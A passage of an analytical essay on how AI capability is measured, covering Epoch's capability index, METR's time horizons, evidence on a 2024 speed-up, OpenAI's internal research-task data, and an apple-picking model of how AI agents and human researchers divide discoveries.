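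Ho and colleagues tried a straight line of this kind, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent. It accounted for 86.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with 86.4 per cent for the logistic curve, and the two predicted scores held back from the calculation about equally well. The benchmark data therefore give little reason to prefer one to the other, even though the choice affects distances.

This choice probably doesn't matter much for long-run comparisons, because the logistic curve is nearly straight between about 20 and 80 per cent and most models score in that range on at least one benchmark. The choice has more effect on the distances between neighbouring models.

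A more serious difficulty is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without this assumption, someone could double every gap above GPT-4, redraw each benchmark's curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The scores would then determine only the order of the models. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, which is true given this assumption, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

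New benchmarks can also change the scale. Suppose a new test has a slope of 2, but the calculation puts it at 1. When models improve from 27 to 73 per cent on that test, the index rises by two units when the true gain is one. The calculation can estimate the slope correctly only if older tests also measure the same models well, and the older tests are often too easy for the newest models. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, on which nearly every model scores close to zero.

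New tests can skew the scale as well as stretch it, because choosing which tests to include also determines how much weight each kind of test gets. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in Ho and colleagues' method. To check how much their results depended on the selection, they left out benchmarks at random 100 times. The best models' rate of improvement had a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95 per cent of the results between 0.43 and 0.64, so no single benchmark affects the rate very much. But leaving out tests at random keeps the same general mix of old and new ones, so this check couldn't reveal a distortion caused by changes in the kinds of tests people write.

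### How METR turns success rates into hours

METR's tasks come with an outside measure of difficulty, which is how long they take people. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it, about four software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks there are too few valid times, and an expert's figure takes their place. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

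P(success) = σ(*α*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *α* is how sharply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has an even chance of success. This is the same formula as the ECI's, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty.

If the logarithms are to base 2 and *α* is 0.6, an agent with a horizon of one hour at 50 per cent success succeeds on 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 per cent success is 12 minutes. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together.

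The time horizon grows exponentially when an agent's raw score grows at a steady rate. A test might have ten tasks that take one minute, ten that take two, ten that take four, and so on up to 512 minutes. An agent that can do everything up to eight minutes passes 40 tasks. Ten more successes raise its horizon to 16 minutes, and the next ten raise it to 32. METR's tasks are spread out in roughly this way, from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of raw score.

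This doesn't make the exponential growth an illusion. METR timed the tasks separately, and agents could have progressed from 8 minutes to 16 and then only to 24. The close fit that Ho and colleagues found between their index and the logarithm of the time horizon follows the formula

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

By this formula, the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a 48-fold increase in the horizon, close to the 45-fold increase in METR's own figures. The straight line of the ECI and the steep curve of the time horizon therefore describe the same progress. The time horizon also rises steadily when the vertical axis shows the logarithm of hours instead of hours.

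One argument for the logarithm is that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. An adult recalls 7 × 8 in a second, might take an hour over a hard school problem, and could need months of study before attempting a question from a doctoral exam. Few people would say that a doctoral student is a million times better at mathematics than a child who has just learned the times tables. Psychologists who model how long people take to answer test questions commonly assume that the time grows exponentially with the question's difficulty minus the person's ability. If this also holds for software tasks, an agent's time horizon will rise exponentially when its ability rises steadily.

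A task's length therefore also depends on who does it. On tasks from METR's own codebase, METR's staff were roughly ten times as fast as the engineers it had hired for comparison. Using slower or faster people would change every horizon, but if every horizon changed by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same.

### A jump from 293 to 719 minutes

The estimated time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, an increase of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, this one update would have added more capability than all the progress before it, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update was worth 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. That is still a large step for a few months, but a more believable one.

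The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the figure for Opus 4.5. Better data might shrink this jump, but other jumps would raise the same problem, because each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined. The move from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 also added more minutes than all earlier progress.

If AI ability really is growing this fast, then by the same reasoning a doctoral student is vastly more able than a school pupil. "A hundred times better" would also be much less impressive than it sounds, since an AI could be a hundred times better than an average physicist and still be far from discovering general relativity.

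### Ten times longer is not always the same step

A logarithmic scale treats every tenfold increase as equal. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula requires difficulty to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others but could never fall. Their more elaborate version also gives each task its own difficulty, so one 20-minute task can be harder than another.

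Their curve is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. For an AI system, the half-hour tasks in METR's collection are hardly more difficult than the two-minute ones. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their predictions were more accurate than those of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons for these systems fall outside METR's confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest systems, so the re-analysis casts little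 doubt on the recent figures. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend either.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly from which tasks it passed, without converting the result into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability at these tasks but a worse measure of time. The distinction could matter more in future because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than a day. If it flattens again, the horizon could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models.

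### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both scales give evidence of a speed-up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' capabilities over time and found the best fit with a bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. METR had separately noticed that the doubling time of the horizon seemed to fall from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75. Epoch AI has since found a bend in an index made only from mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

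The bend also had a plausible cause in the reasoning models that arrived that autumn. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October was a reasoning model. The estimated date of the bend is some months too early for this explanation, but it is probably imprecise because it is based on so few leading models.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on invented data that contained no acceleration, and it wrongly reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that need more evidence. Their threshold for reporting an acceleration was a ratio of 2, and the 2024 bend fell just below it.

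Sceptics argue that the apparent speed-up may come from the benchmarks. Around the time reasoning models arrived, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks those models do best. Benchmarks released since 2024 also have estimated slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. If the calculation still underestimates the newer slopes, the newer part of the scale is stretched, and steady progress would look like a speed-up. This would affect WeirdML less, because it is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, and the mathematics index more, because it consists mostly of recent, steep tests.

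The time horizon may have a similar flaw. The shortest quarter or so of METR's tasks are mostly single actions that take a person seconds, while most of the others need many steps. Suppose an agent's success rate at each step improves from 99 to 99.5 per cent. Its score on a one-step task hardly changes, but its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37 to 61 per cent. As agents moved from the short tasks to the long ones, their scores could have started to climb faster even if their reliability at each step kept improving at the same pace. If so, the ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024 partly because both came to rely on more sensitive tests.

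Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability follow METR's trend so closely that the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is unlikely to have caused the bend. But their model gives every task the same slope, so it couldn't have detected a difference in sensitivity between short and long tasks.

Pretraining loss doesn't settle whether general capability has improved faster, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The evidence supports a speed-up on the kinds of problem that reasoning models were built for, but it is much weaker for a near-doubling in the pace of general capability.

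The same doubt applies to more recent comparisons. METR's figure of 1.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic is a ratio of slopes on the company's own version of the ECI. If the upper part of the scale were stretched by half, the real ratio would be about 1.3, and a confidence interval calculated on that scale wouldn't allow for this. METR also had estimates from staff who used the company's best internal model. The Indian Express reports that they considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure of a few months earlier. Such estimates make a speed-up more likely, but can't show whether it was 1.3-fold or 1.9-fold.

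### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR has had to keep adding harder tasks so that it can measure newer models. To estimate a horizon, it needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that the agent can't. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its abilities. METR (2026) had enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 that January, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It found that most of the differences between its old and new estimates came from the change in tasks and random variation between runs.

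Long tasks are hard to time because someone has to spend days doing them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. The hours at the top of the scale are therefore mostly experts' guesses about how long a person would take.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's next set of results. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

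The full title of their report adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. As models pass more of the tasks that a computer can mark, more of the tasks they still fail need human judgement to mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but such results are difficult to put on the same scale as the 27 hours. If no model can produce a useful evaluation, the task sets no lower limit on any model's horizon, and there may be no agreed human time for it.

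### Measured horizons and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rates them on 16 kinds of messiness. The average task has 3.2 of these, and no task has more than 8. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reviews the differences that METR itself lists: a computer can mark every task, no task involves other agents, few require economical use of a scarce resource, and very few have a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the results have almost no bearing on whether AI will replace workers. Internal data from AI companies now allow a more direct check.

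OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish real research tasks without help. The first two rows of this table give its figures. The other two are a rough calculation from them, which places each group of tasks at the geometric middle of its range and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
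| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizon of 2.2 hours is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. It still seems to have been doubling about every five months, though that is slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80 per cent horizon is even less certain, because it lies well outside the range of the data. It differs little between March and October, because success fell more gradually with task length in October than in March.

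Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons and compares these with the companies' own data at 80 per cent success. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

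Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved, but that research as a whole has not accelerated significantly.

The direction of Naam's comparison is convincing, but the size of the gap depends heavily on two choices. One is the conversion from ECI scores. It gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for September, but METR's highest measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50 per cent, and an agent's 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. So part of the 133-fold gap arises because the extrapolation overshot METR's measurements. The other choice is the 80 per cent threshold. Using METR's measured horizons at 50 per cent, the gap was about fourteenfold in March, if Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is the comparison, and about twelvefold in the autumn.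 The margins of error are too wide for these figures to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

A high threshold is also sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. In a real company, some requests are mistaken or depend on a broken system. If 15 per cent of tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Part of the gap would then reflect the state of the workplace rather than the ability of the agent, although an employer would still have to deal with the failures. METR removes faulty tasks from its collection when it finds them.

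Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. If researchers have been handing over harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress. But they may also avoid giving agents tasks that look hopeless, which would make the agents seem more capable at research as a whole than they are.

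Results vary greatly between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks and 43 per cent of work on research infrastructure. It also reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Some of the variation may arise because the tasks in some groups are shorter. But other studies suggest that, outside software, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite one study in which this time was only weakly related to AI success at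 understanding videos, and another that found the same across a wide range of economically useful tasks.

### Natural and arbitrary units

Some critics of capability charts distinguish measures with natural units from those whose units depend on how someone put a test together. FrontierMath, a set of 300 very hard mathematics problems, gives scores of the second kind. If a model's score rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. It may have become a much better mathematician, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. A different selection of problems would have given a different rise. On this view, people can use the score to rank models roughly or to record when a model first does something, but not to show that progress has slowed or that AI is halfway to automating mathematics. Combining many such scores may not help, because test writers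 tend to follow the same fashions, so 20 benchmarks may provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

Natural units measure things people would care about even without the test, such as the hours of work an agent can do, the profit it makes, or how much faster a person works with its help. Other units come from the rules of an activity. In chess, a 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, whoever the players are. A capability scale would have the same property if every test had the same slope, since one more unit would then multiply the odds of success on every task by the same factor. The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes.

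A unit can be natural and still not measure capability. A student who gets 75 per cent of exam questions right has three times the odds of success of a student who gets 50 per cent, but isn't three times as good at the subject. Pretraining loss, another example, is exact, and its units don't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, although its value does depend on the test text. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in writing. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8, and one model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions after an upgrade at about 0.76. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the numbers.

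Hours are a useful unit because employers already pay for them. An agent that can do eight-hour jobs can take on work that an agent limited to one-hour jobs can't, and a company can estimate what that work costs. But the horizon doesn't convert directly into output. While it rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of how AI affects software developers' speed gave results from about 20 per cent slower to about 20 per cent faster. The later study is hard to interpret because developers chose which tasks to submit and reported their times unreliably, but neither result looks close to a fivefold change in speed.

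Money is the unit that comes closest to what a buyer wants to know. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power and 40 per cent of its people. Managers can use these units to make decisions, but the answers are guesses about a hypothetical exchange. Actual spending is easier to observe but harder to interpret. At list prices, the median researcher's use of agents rose by 62 per cent between September and October, to $2,400 a day. Much of this rise could come from people running more agents at once, and a change in prices would also alter the figure even if the agents stayed the same.

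Defenders of arbitrary scales also argue that a trend can be useful for prediction even if its units have no meaning. If a quantity has risen in a straight line for years, extending the line is a reasonable forecast, however the scale was stretched to make it straight. Ho and colleagues tried this with the data available at the start of September 2024, and their forecast was slightly too low because reasoning models were about to appear. Their published results can also be used for a later test. They estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that rate and their formula for converting capability into a time horizon give about 38 hours by November 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours is half a doubling lower, or roughly two months of progress. However, the forecast is for METR's kind of task. Predicting success at OpenAI's own research would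 require a separate curve, fitted to OpenAI's data, that allows for the difference between monitoring a training run and writing the code that serves a model.

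## Equal results that leave different work to do

Better units wouldn't solve the problem of the human and the robot who each picked four apples but left their trees in different states. Cunningham and Shetty turn that drawing into a mathematical model, in which each apple is an improvement that nobody has yet made to an algorithm. The robot stands for an AI agent, and its reach, λ, is the share of apples low enough for it to pick. The human can reach the whole tree.

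Neither picker knows where the apples are, so both have to search. The agent finds low apples at a rate *r*<sub>A</sub> for each unit of money spent on it, and the human finds apples of both kinds at a rate *r*<sub>H</sub>. Each rate is a proportion of the apples still within reach, so both pickers find fewer as the tree empties. After spending of *x*<sub>A</sub> on the agent and *x*<sub>H</sub> on the human,

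apples remaining = λ exp(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − λ) exp(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub>),

where exp(*z*) means *e*<sup>*z*</sup>. The first term is the share of apples that are low and unpicked, which both kinds of spending reduce. The second term is the share that are high and unpicked, which only human spending reduces.

### Two trees with 60 apples left

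If a tree has 100 apples, half of them low, and *r*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *r*<sub>H</sub> = 0.1, the agent finds low apples ten times as fast as the human for the same money. After *x* units of spending, an agent working alone leaves 50*e*<sup>−*x*</sup> low apples and all 50 high ones. The total falls to 60 when *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> = 0.2, which takes ln 5, or about 1.61, units. A human working alone leaves 100*e*<sup>−0.1*x*</sup> apples, reaching 60 after 10 ln(5/3), or about 5.11, units.

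| | Agent's tree | Human's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Low apples left | 10 | 30 |
| High apples left | 50 | 30 |
| Total left | 60 | 60 |
| Picked by one more unit of agent effort | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| Picked by one more unit of human effort | 5.7 | 5.7 |

With one unit of effort, a human picks about 9.5 per cent of the apples on a tree, high or low, and so gets the same number from either tree. An agent picks 63 per cent of the low apples and none of the high ones, so it gets three times as many from the tree the human worked on as from the other. The total of 60 is enough to predict the human's progress, but predicting the agent's progress requires both numbers.

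Standard economic models of research count past discoveries only as a total. In Charles Jones's well-known 1995 model, the growth of knowledge depends on current research effort and the existing stock of knowledge, so two fields with the same stock and the same effort have the same future. This is a reasonable simplification if people do all the research, just as the total is enough to describe the two trees while only humans pick from them. It is no longer reasonable once some of the researchers can make only certain kinds of discovery.

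### Early leads and repeated runs

On an untouched tree, the agent picks 32 apples with the first unit of spending, and the human picks 10. However, the agent can never pick more than 50, and the human overtakes it when each has spent about 6.9 units.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering. With a total of two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour scores take the best result from separate attempts, so they measure the benefit of more attempts, which may differ from the benefit of giving one person or agent more time.

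*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests why agents fall behind. Broadly, an agent either does a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all, so spending more achieves little once the cheaper tasks have run out.

For the same reason, the value of agents' work doesn't add up across runs. An agent and a human each pick about 50 apples with their first 6.9 units of effort. Another 6.9 units of human effort picks 25 more, but another 6.9 units of agent effort picks almost nothing. If 6.9 units were a researcher's weekly cost, one agent run would do a week's work and a second would add almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty value the agents of March 2026 at about a week of professional labour in one passage and around a month in another, so their estimate is very rough. Multiplying either figure by the number of runs would overstate the value of the agents' work.

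### Dependence on the starting point

An evaluator might measure the agent's ability by the budget at which the human overtakes it, which METR calls the expenditure horizon. On the human's tree, with 30 low and 30 high apples left, the horizon is again 6.9 units, because human work doesn't change the mix of low and high apples. On the agent's tree, with 10 low and 50 high, it is only 1.3 units. The same agent would appear about a fifth as capable, just because another agent had already picked from the tree.

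The starting point also limits how far an agent can get. It can bring the total down to 30 if it starts from the human's tree, but only to 50 from an untouched one. A new agent may therefore set a record on a problem that people have worked on for years, yet be unable to repeat their work from scratch.

A good starting point can be hard to find in practice. METR (2026) tested agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. When METR started the agents from a record set in November 2024, the agents made improvements that later contestants had already published, and Claude Opus 4.7 referred to one of them by name. METR therefore used a record from March 2026, which the agents' training data was less likely to have covered. But that record already included an improvement generated by AI,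 so an agent had already found some of the easier improvements.

### Agents first, then humans

Now suppose a laboratory can divide its budget between agents and people. At the beginning, the agent picks apples at a rate of 50 per unit of spending, and the human at a rate of 10. The agent's rate is always equal to the number of low apples left, which will be called *L*, and the human's is a tenth of all the apples left. The rates are equal when *L* = 0.1(*L* + 50), so that *L* is about 5.6. Reducing the low apples from 50 to 5.6 takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of agent spending. In general, the best amount to spend on the agent is

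*x*<sub>A</sub> = (1/*r*<sub>A</sub>) ln[λ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>H</sub>) / ((1 − λ)*r*<sub>H</sub>)],

as long as λ*r*<sub>A</sub> is greater than *r*<sub>H</sub> and the budget is large enough. Everything beyond this amount should go to the human. Human effort reduces the low and high apples in the same proportion, so the agent never becomes the better buy again.

With a budget of 10 units, this plan leaves about 25 apples. Spending the whole budget on the human would leave 37, and spending it all on the agent would leave 50. The order doesn't change the final total, but starting with the agent brings the gains sooner.

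It is hard to say how much of the result belongs to each picker. Working alone with the same spending, the agent would have picked 44 apples and the human 54, for a total of 98. Together they picked only about 75 because they were competing for the low apples. A company that valued its agents and staff by what each could have done alone would count some of the work twice.

Cunningham and Shetty conclude that a new agent should produce a one-time jump in progress. The agent picks the apples it can reach, people return to work, and the number of remaining apples then falls at the same percentage rate as before. In models where AI multiplies researchers' productivity or supplies extra researchers, better AI instead makes research permanently faster.

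### Shallow and deep improvements

The nanoGPT speedrun has a public record of each improvement, so anyone can check what kinds of improvement agents find. In April, METR (2026) classified by depth the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A shallow improvement might adopt an existing software library or adjust a setting, while a moderate one adapts a known idea in a way that takes expertise. A deep improvement is a new idea or an unexpected borrowing from another field, and a breakthrough is new research that many other developers go on to use.

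Shallow and moderate improvements together made training about 21 times as fast. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that speed by about another 1.5. One breakthrough was Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers later used it in much larger models. But just switching to a new library, FlexAttention, gave a 30 per cent speed-up. An agent that can do only shallow work might still be very valuable, at least on a problem where nobody has done that work.

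Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and none was a deep improvement. According to Cunningham and Shetty, one agent replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2 per cent, and another combined two operations on the graphics processors, for about 0.9 per cent. METR warns that four cases can't show that agents' contributions are shallower than people's, since four recent human records picked at random might look similar. One agent also found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

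Published records also leave out failed attempts, so in July METR ran six models itself, spending up to $10,000 on each run. The models started from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the better models' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. The maintainer did like its redesign of how the program loads data, the sort of change people often contribute.

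The same work allows a rough check of the model's prediction about people. If the remaining apples stand for training time, each 1 per cent cut should take the same amount of labour as the time falls. METR estimated that each cut took about 16 hours of human labour throughout the fall from 3 minutes to 1.5. The estimate relies on interviews with two contributors and on a language model's rough estimates from the code, and METR doubts that the figure would stay constant over a wider range.

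Other agents have found similar gains. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let one work for about two days on a small training program he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that improved the program and could be combined. Together, these reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy said the gains were real but the work wasn't groundbreaking research. Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best versions, sped up one component used in training Gemini models by 23 per cent. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that this shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide by improving how Google schedules its computing jobs.

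If optimisation problems had many easy improvements left, good agents should have produced visible jumps in public records. METR looked at seven long-running series, including the nanoGPT contest, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of a commercial solver for planning problems. None had clearly accelerated by August 2026. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, had risen sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. AI was involved in at least 15 of the 36 discoveries, and 12 of those 15 vulnerabilities were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

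One explanation is that the optimisation problems had few easy gains left, while ordinary software had many. But companies have also spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities, and AI developers may be keeping their best optimisations secret, so the public series can't show how much agents have contributed inside the laboratories.

### Hard problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can find more than easy gains comes from mathematics. METR cites three problems that people solved with AI in 2026, all from lists that leading mathematicians had already drawn up. Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. The conjecture was one of the 18 problems that Stephen Smale proposed in 1998 for the next century. OpenAI's Astra answered half of a question on a list by Ben Green by constructing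 a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that permutations of finite sets can't approximate. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled another of Green's problems.

Earlier in the year, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI as good at working through a long list of open problems and solving the easiest ones. By his count, people had solved about 50 of Paul Erdős's problems with AI assistance, and about 600 remained. It is hard to describe the three results from the lists by Smale and Green as solutions to the easiest problems. Still, a problem can stay open for decades because nobody has looked in the right place. OpenAI's Pachocki has argued that simple ideas in research often go unnoticed for years, according to The Free Press Journal. A counterexample in particular may be hard to find but easy to check.

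How much these results count against the apple-picking model depends on what "low" means. Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one that the agent can reach, however difficult people think it is. Under that definition, anything an agent discovers is a low apple, including the Jacobian counterexample, so the definition alone can't be wrong. The model's testable claims are that a given agent's gains run out, that running it again adds little, and that earlier work by agents reduces its gains more than earlier work by people does. The mathematical results don't contradict any of these, but they undermine the further claim that agents can reach only shallow discoveries.

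People may not be able to reach everything agents can. In the model, a human finds every kind of apple at the same slow rate, so the agent's only advantage is speed. If AI can find some proofs that people practically cannot, the tree needs a third group of apples that only the agent can pick. The total then no longer predicts even the human's progress.

AI may be starting to contribute deeper ideas to AI research too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they had developed some of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex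 with identifying key insights. Another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

These accounts don't fit easily into a model where each apple has one picker. Cunningham and Shetty deliberately leave out AI that helps people work faster, although they aren't sure whether it currently matters more than AI that works alone. An idea that a person had and Codex made workable would have to count as an apple that neither could have picked alone.

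### A reach that grows

In the basic model, an agent's reach is fixed, but in practice reach differs between agents and has grown quickly. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 models on another version of the nanoGPT contest, where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. After a day, GPT-5.5 had closed 8 per cent of the gap and Claude Fable 5 had closed 41 per cent.

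A new agent also changes which apples count as low. Suppose a taller robot, with a reach of 0.7, comes to the tree where the first robot left 10 low and 50 high apples. It can reach 20 of those 50, so for it the tree has 30 low and 30 high apples, the same split that the human's tree had for the first robot. One unit of effort would get the taller robot 19 apples from this tree, while the first robot would pick 6. Predicting the progress of both robots would take three numbers, one for each band of heights. Laboratories that expect a series of new agents would need more.

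Even for a single agent, the limit seems to be less sharp than in the apple model. In the example, an agent that has spent 1.61 units picks 8 more apples by doubling its spending, 2 more by doubling it again, and almost none with a third doubling. In METR's July runs, the newer models kept gaining roughly the same amount with each doubling, even as spending reached thousands of dollars. Gains would tail off this slowly if some low apples were much harder to find than others, because the agent would still be finding the hard ones after it had picked the easy ones.

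Claude Fable 5's long run supports the same conclusion. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that it reached 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after 8.7 days. It saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, so its progress slowed markedly but did not stop. Muse Spark 1.1 came much closer to stopping, saving 50 steps in the first day and only 8 in the next 2.7 days. Prime Intellect continued the runs that looked promising, so the long runs may make agents in general look more persistent than they are.

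The prediction of one-time jumps also depends on reach staying the same for long enough to notice the pause between them. If companies release better agents every few months, each agent's jump may begin before the previous one has finished, and overall progress will look smooth, as Cunningham and Shetty expected. It is then hard to tell a series of jumps from a lasting acceleration by looking at a company's overall rate of progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which could fit either pattern. Running one unchanged agent for a long time is a better test.

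In a second version of the model, the robot eats the apples and grows, which represents AI improving the next generation of AI. Suppose each apple makes the robot β centimetres taller, and the next centimetre of the tree has *f* apples. If β × *f* is greater than 1, each centimetre the robot grows leads to more than a centimetre of further growth, and it keeps growing without human help. If β × *f* is less than 1, the robot's growth dies out until people pick more of the high apples. In this model, whether AI can keep improving itself depends partly on how many discoveries are just beyond its present reach, which a count of past discoveries doesn't measure.

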